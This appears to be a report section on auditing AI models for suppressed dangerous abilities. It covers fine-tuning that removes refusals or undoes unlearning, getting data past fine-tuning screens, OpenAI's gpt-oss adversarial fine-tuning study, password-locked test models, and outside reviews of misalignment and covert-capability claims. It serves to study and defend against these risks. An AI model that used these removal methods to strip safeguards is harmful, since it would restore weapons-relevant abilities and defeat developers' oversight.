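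OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were closer to real use, since the model could browse the web and had to carry out hacking tasks from beginning to end. But the tests used practice challenges with known solutions, and finding a way into a real network may take weeks. A developer can allow for this difference by setting the limit well below the score that would be dangerous. Deciding how far below requires some record of how test scores relate to harm, and there is little such record for the worst harms.

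### Why the bound expires

A failed attempt at revival is evidence only about methods and tools that existed on the day of the test. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out latent abilities in models, sometimes long after release. Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a household safe, which may certify that an expert with a limited set of common tools could not open it within 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. It would be much less useful if better drills came out every few months and the owner could never replace the safe.

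A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the test when somebody publishes a better method, and restrict or withdraw the model if the model fails. Once the weights are public, a new test can show that the old bound no longer holds, but the company can't take the model back. Tamirisa and colleagues expect attackers to get around their own defence eventually, and recommend tamper resistance only as a supplement to other protections.

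The bound can also weaken because existing methods become easier to use. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that much of the difficulty in undoing a safeguard is engineering, which other AI models can increasingly help with. Someone who could not have run a stable training job in 2024 may now have an assistant that sets one up and fixes its errors. This would change little for an auditor who assumed a skilled attacker, but one who relied on attackers being unskilled would have to start again.

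Comparisons with other public models may stay valid longer. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A new fine-tuning method would probably improve both models, so the gap between them may stay small even as both become more dangerous. The comparison supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk at the time, which is weaker than the claim that gpt-oss is safe.

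In the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one commenter considers strict guarantees against all future elicitation unachievable, but distinguishes them from forecasts of a range of capabilities. A developer might agree in advance, for example, to treat a model as dangerous if the top of the 95% range crosses a set level. The developer could base this range on past gains from better fine-tuning, tools and prompts. The range would have to be much wider for a model with public weights than for one the developer can retest every six months, because the forecast has to cover every method anyone invents while copies are still in use.

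## What an audit has to cover for each kind of release

A forecast of what a model could become depends on who might change it, which depends mostly on how the company releases the model. The scope of an audit should therefore depend on the kind of release.

### A closed chat service

Users of a chat service can write prompts, upload documents and, in many products, connect tools. They cannot modify the model, but they can make a very large number of attempts. If a harmful answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who sends 200 prompts has an 18% chance of seeing one, while a service that receives a million such requests will give about a thousand harmful answers. The auditor should therefore test with every tool that users will have and make many attempts at the requests that matter most.

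The audit also has to cover every version the company serves. Companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, usually by rounding its weights, which can undo a small edit. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5. The company needs a new audit when it trains the model further, compresses it differently, gives it a new tool or lets it work longer on a task.

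When users can't fine-tune a model, fine-tuning is still worth including in the audit because it gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out. It also matters if someone steals the weights, because a thief can alter them freely. An auditor who doesn't consider theft should state that the conclusion depends on the company's security.

### A closed model that customers can fine-tune

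A company that offers a fine-tuning service decides how many examples customers may upload, which training methods they may use and whether they may fine-tune the same model again, so the auditor can look up the largest modification budget a customer can have. The auditor should run the largest job the service allows as well as very small ones, since ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The training data should include harmless examples, which can also weaken safety training or bring back names the model was made to forget.

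It helps to run the same fine-tuning jobs twice, once through the customers' interface and once with the company's data screening switched off. If an ability returns only with screening off, the company is relying on its screening, and the auditor should try to get harmful data past it. The company can also test each customer's fine-tuned model automatically, but these tests will miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

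Another audit would be needed after a new base model, higher limits, a new training method or a newly published attack that fits within the limits. Audits are still needed when a provider closes the service to new jobs, as OpenAI is doing, because customers' existing models keep running and a change to their tools could still matter.

### Public weights

An audit of a model with public weights should cover fine-tuning, pruning, edits that remove refusals, added tools, and combinations of these. Its budget should match that of the most capable group that would plausibly misuse the model. This budget has an upper limit, because a group that could build an equally good model from scratch would gain little from altering this one.

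The auditor should test every size the company plans to publish, along with any version from before safety training. She should also make and test compressed copies, because other people will make them after the release, as the count by 10a Labs showed.

A later audit can't lead to a recall, so the first one needs a wide safety margin. Retesting is still useful when a better fine-tuning method appears, because it can provide a warning to people who defend laboratories or computer networks and help the company decide whether to publish its next model.

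### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most detailed published example of such an audit. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities.

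For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and internal biology data. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where it trailed human experts most. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, so whether it was weaker than o3 depends partly on which tests one counts.

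The cybersecurity training used 264 practice hacking challenges. Scores on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points.

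The cybersecurity training may have been too weak, since it changed so little. An auditor repeating the study could check this by running the same training on a model with a known hidden hacking ability.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with two kinds of model. For biology, a version of o3 that did not refuse requests represented what an attacker might get from a closed model. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune these three, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. That error is cautious when judging whether a release makes matters worse, but it doesn't help establish how dangerous gpt-oss is.

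The study also tested one attempt to limit what the model learned. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but not in o4-mini's, a closed model with similar general ability. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the text on a subject evidently limits what a model learns much less than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

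The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but Wallace and colleagues did not treat them as a final judgement of the risk. The risk also depends on likely attackers and available safeguards. They list several reasons why they may have underestimated gpt-oss, including small training sets, simple tools and no further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn about comparing each release only with what is already public. Several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level, so a developer also needs an absolute limit.

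There is little sign that other developers have followed OpenAI's example. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but it was Anthropic that tested the model without safety restrictions. That test covers only the first stage of what OpenAI did, because removing refusals falls far short of training a model to be as capable as possible.

### The access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues sort access into levels according to the tests that each allows.

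| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Run test questions and search for harmful prompts |
| Some internal numbers, such as word probabilities | Use those numbers to guide the search |
| Use of the weights without permission to copy them | Fine-tune the model, calculate gradients and study activations |
| Training data, code, settings and internal test results | Trace faults to their source and design better tests |

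Access to a model's weights and access to the developer's records are separate, and an auditor may have only one. Fine-tuning tests require both. Casper and colleagues note that finding good training settings can take weeks or months, and the developer has usually done this already. An auditor who starts without those settings may run a weak attack and wrongly conclude from its failure that the model is safe. Records of the pretraining data would also show whether it covered the subject. To judge an unlearning method, the auditor needs the weights from before and after it was applied.

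Developers worry that this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely on the developer's machines or work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Remote access needs careful design because some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model. The risk of a leak matters little when a company is about to publish the weights anyway. In that case, auditors need at least as much access as the public will have, so they can test what the public will be able to do.

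### What the rules require

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, and to match what relevant misusers could realistically do. They also agree to update their safety reports when further training or new tools materially change a model. For a model with public weights, these commitments seem to call for something like OpenAI's study, but the code sets no minimum number of examples, training steps or dollars.

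California's SB 53 is much less specific. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they decide whether a modification to a model is substantial. They must also publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the law does not specify how hard a developer must try to bring out a model's abilities, and it does not require tests of what outsiders could do by fine-tuning the model.

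New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither a published framework nor an annual audit guarantees that anyone will fine-tune the model to look for suppressed abilities.

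Companies have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. How much that pledge helps auditors find suppressed abilities will depend on the access and computing power they get.

### What an outside reviewer could establish

Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show how much access matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. An outsider could test such a claim by trying to bring out more ability than the company found.

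Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely solely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not tell from the report alone what stronger elicitation would have found. A verdict based on limited capabilities could be wrong if the tests understated those capabilities.

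Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had shared material besides drafts of its report, so its access terms had not simply widened over time.

METR had much more access for two assessments published in November, but could not publish all of what it learned. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main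 conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, whereas they can check the reasoning in the October review, whose reviewers saw little.

Under terms Anthropic announced in October, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. To look for suppressed abilities, the researchers would also need permission and enough computing power to fine-tune the models.

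### The case for a narrower audit

Testing this much is expensive, but the cost does not have to be the same for every developer. A developer can begin with cheap tests and stop if the model is far too weak to be dangerous even after fine-tuning. Expensive training is easiest to justify for a few severe risks, when cheaper tests have left real doubt. OpenAI could use its own training software and assume an attacker with millions of dollars, but a university that publishes a small model could not. If the law required such a test for every release, only large companies might be able to publish weights.

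A wide audit can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor may have to train a version that can, and somebody might then steal that version or copy the method. Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private, published only an outline of their training, and mostly tested the model on harmless tasks that require similar skills. These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it, so an auditor should stop making a model more capable once the result is clear enough to decide on the release.

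An audit is meant to predict the consequences of a release, including what other people might do to the model. Some developers may reasonably object that they are not to blame for what others do, but they still have to decide whether to release the model. The objection has some force when an attacker supplies most of the ability. One more release adds little if a group needs a million expert examples and could use them equally well on any public model. But if 50 examples are enough for this model and no other, the developer has contributed most of what the group needs. Giving a comparable public model the same fine-tuning would help show which case applies.

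### A worked plan for one ability

The following example plan and all its figures are invented. A company wants to publish a model with 30 billion parameters. The company suspects the model can work out why laboratory procedures with viruses have failed, which could help a novice. The original model correctly answered 62% of a private set of questions about such failures. After unlearning, it answers 12% correctly. Specialists think a score of 55% would be dangerous, so the company sets its limit at 40% to allow for better methods later.

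The auditor first tests her fine-tuning method on a copy of the original model. She trains the copy to show the ability only when given a password, then tries to restore the ability by fine-tuning without the password. If the copy's score doesn't return to at least 56%, about nine-tenths of the original, she has to improve the fine-tuning before she can treat a failure to restore the ability in the unlearned model as evidence that it is gone. The audit then has four stages.

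| Stage | Tests | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts | Web search, worked examples and ten attempts at each question | $5,000, 1 week |
| 2. Small fine-tuning | 50 training examples, with 60 combinations of method, learning rate and seed, then 59 repeats of the best setting with new seeds | $5,000, 1 week |
| 3. Large fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with tools and data written by specialists | $1 million, 8 weeks |
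| 4. Other versions | The two best attacks on each smaller or compressed version | $50,000, 2 weeks |

After each stage, the auditor tests the best result on 500 new questions, because the top score from many runs may be partly luck. The model passes if the top of the 95% range for its score is below 40%. With 500 questions, a score of 33% passes because its range is about 29% to 37%, but a score of 36% fails because its range just reaches 40%.

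She stops the whole audit at the first failure. More training would make the model more dangerous without changing the decision, so she records the result and has the company delete the altered weights. If the model keeps passing, each stage ends when the budget runs out. Stage 3 can also end early if doubling the amount of training twice in a row adds less than two points each time and the same training still works on the password-locked copy.

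Suppose the model scores 14% in stage 1, 29% in stage 2 and 33% in stage 3, but a compressed copy reaches 37% in stage 4. The range for that copy goes up to about 41%, so the company should not publish the weights, even though the full-size model passed. It could train a new model on filtered data, or offer this one as a chat service without fine-tuning. If the company wants to claim that unlearning removed the knowledge, it also needs a reference model that never learned the subject.

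For a chat service, the auditor would run the first two stages and repeat them on each version users can reach, treating the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what users could get the model to do with prompts. If the company sells fine-tuning, she would replace stage 3 with the largest fine-tuning job a customer can buy. She would repeat the relevant stages after any change to the model, its tools or the service's limits, and otherwise every six months. Each time, she would use the best methods published since the previous audit.
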